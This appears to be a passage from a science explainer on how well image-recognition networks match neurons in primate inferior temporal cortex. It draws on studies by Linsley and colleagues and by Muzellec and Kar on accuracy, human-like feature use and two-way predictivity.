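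They first looked at scores on Brain-Score, the public benchmark the York team used to choose its layers. As networks improved at naming the objects in ImageNet photographs, the best of them also predicted IT responses better, until they reached about 70% accuracy and explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate networks tended to predict IT responses less well.

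Linsley and colleagues then tested hundreds of networks from a single software library, which gave them a more uniform set. The neural data came from monkeys that looked at different places in natural images. For human accuracy, the team used an earlier year-long study in which five people labelled 80% of ImageNet's validation pictures. By this measure, 111 networks, or 30%, were as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

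Their last comparison used an online game called ClickMe, in which players highlight the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object. The researchers compared these maps with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The closest match came from a ResNet-50 trained to resist misleading alterations to images. Its maps accounted for about half the variation in people's maps. The match fell sharply in more accurate networks, some of which relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

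It isn't clear which design choices cause the decline. Among the less accurate networks, those with more training data tended to match IT better. Among the more accurate ones, Linsley and colleagues found no link with size, number of layers, type of design or variety of training data. But the decline isn't inevitable. When the researchers trained networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, the match to IT improved, and the networks' vulnerability to misleading alterations became more like people's. This is the best evidence here that making a network more human can change how it copes with difficult images. However, the researchers changed which parts of the picture the network relied on, and didn't make it susceptible to an illusion.

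These findings partly support the York team's choice of older networks. ResNet-18, from 2016, classifies about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, which puts it close to the turning point on Brain-Score. A newer, more accurate static network wouldn't necessarily have been a better model of IT.

The trend may not hold for networks that learn from video. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared many vision models with brain scans of people watching short videos. V-JEPA 2, a family of models that learn by predicting hidden parts of videos, matched the scans best overall. By one common measure, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every brain area, so the measure couldn't show which of these models was most like the brain.

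The two results don't necessarily conflict. Linsley and colleagues studied still photographs and monkey neurons, while the scans averaged over many neurons in people watching videos. Perhaps getting better at naming photographs no longer helps, but learning from moving scenes does. Linsley and colleagues recommend training on changing scenes more like those an infant sees, although they say earlier, smaller attempts had mixed results.

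### Features that the brain may not share

A network can also score well as a brain model while containing much that the brain doesn't. Suppose a network has three units, two that respond exactly as two IT neurons do and one that responds to watermarks. A formula that predicts the neurons from the units can give the third unit a weight of zero, so the network gets a perfect score. Predicting the units from the neurons would reveal the mismatch, because the neurons' activity wouldn't predict the third unit's responses.

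This is the idea behind reverse predictivity, the two-way test from Kar's laboratory. The networks in which Muzellec and Kar found such units often explained about 50% of the variation in IT responses. For *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, a conference abstract, Muzellec and Kar (2025) recorded from 288 sites in two macaques as the animals told objects apart, and collected judgments from 80 people. The asymmetry appeared in networks as different as AlexNet and a vision transformer. The 10% of units that best matched IT also predicted people's and monkeys' performance better than the 10% that matched it worst.

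The 288 recording sites are a tiny sample of IT, so a unit might seem to have no counterpart only because the electrodes missed the right neurons. Comparing the two monkeys showed no such asymmetry, which is some reassurance, but that comparison was between two small, noisy samples of neurons, while the network is complete and noise-free. The behavioural result is harder to explain by missed neurons, because units that only seemed to lack a counterpart should have predicted people's judgments just as well as the others. However, the units that neurons predicted poorly might also be poor at predicting people's judgments because they carry little useful information of any kind.

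The mismatch also depends on the network and on what the animal is doing. Kostousov and Kaushik (2026), in *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks*, note that it is especially large in networks that learn by matching altered copies of the same photograph. The York team applied its IT-derived transformation to three networks, one of which, SimCLR ResNet-50, learned this way. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, a comparison of 38 networks, reports that they predict IT activity less well when monkeys are actively telling objects apart than when they are just looking. The York team also used passive viewing, and scores obtained that way may overstate how well networks match the brain during an active task.

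A feature with no counterpart in IT isn't necessarily a defect. Linsley and colleagues accept that strategies unlike ours may be very valuable for jobs such as analysing medical images. Such a feature becomes a problem when a network is used in place of a person. York University notes that researchers already use such models to help design experiments on human behaviour, including in clinical settings, and that Kar's autism research uses models of the neurotypical brain as a baseline. If that baseline lacked errors that most people make, an ordinary response could look like a sign of autism.
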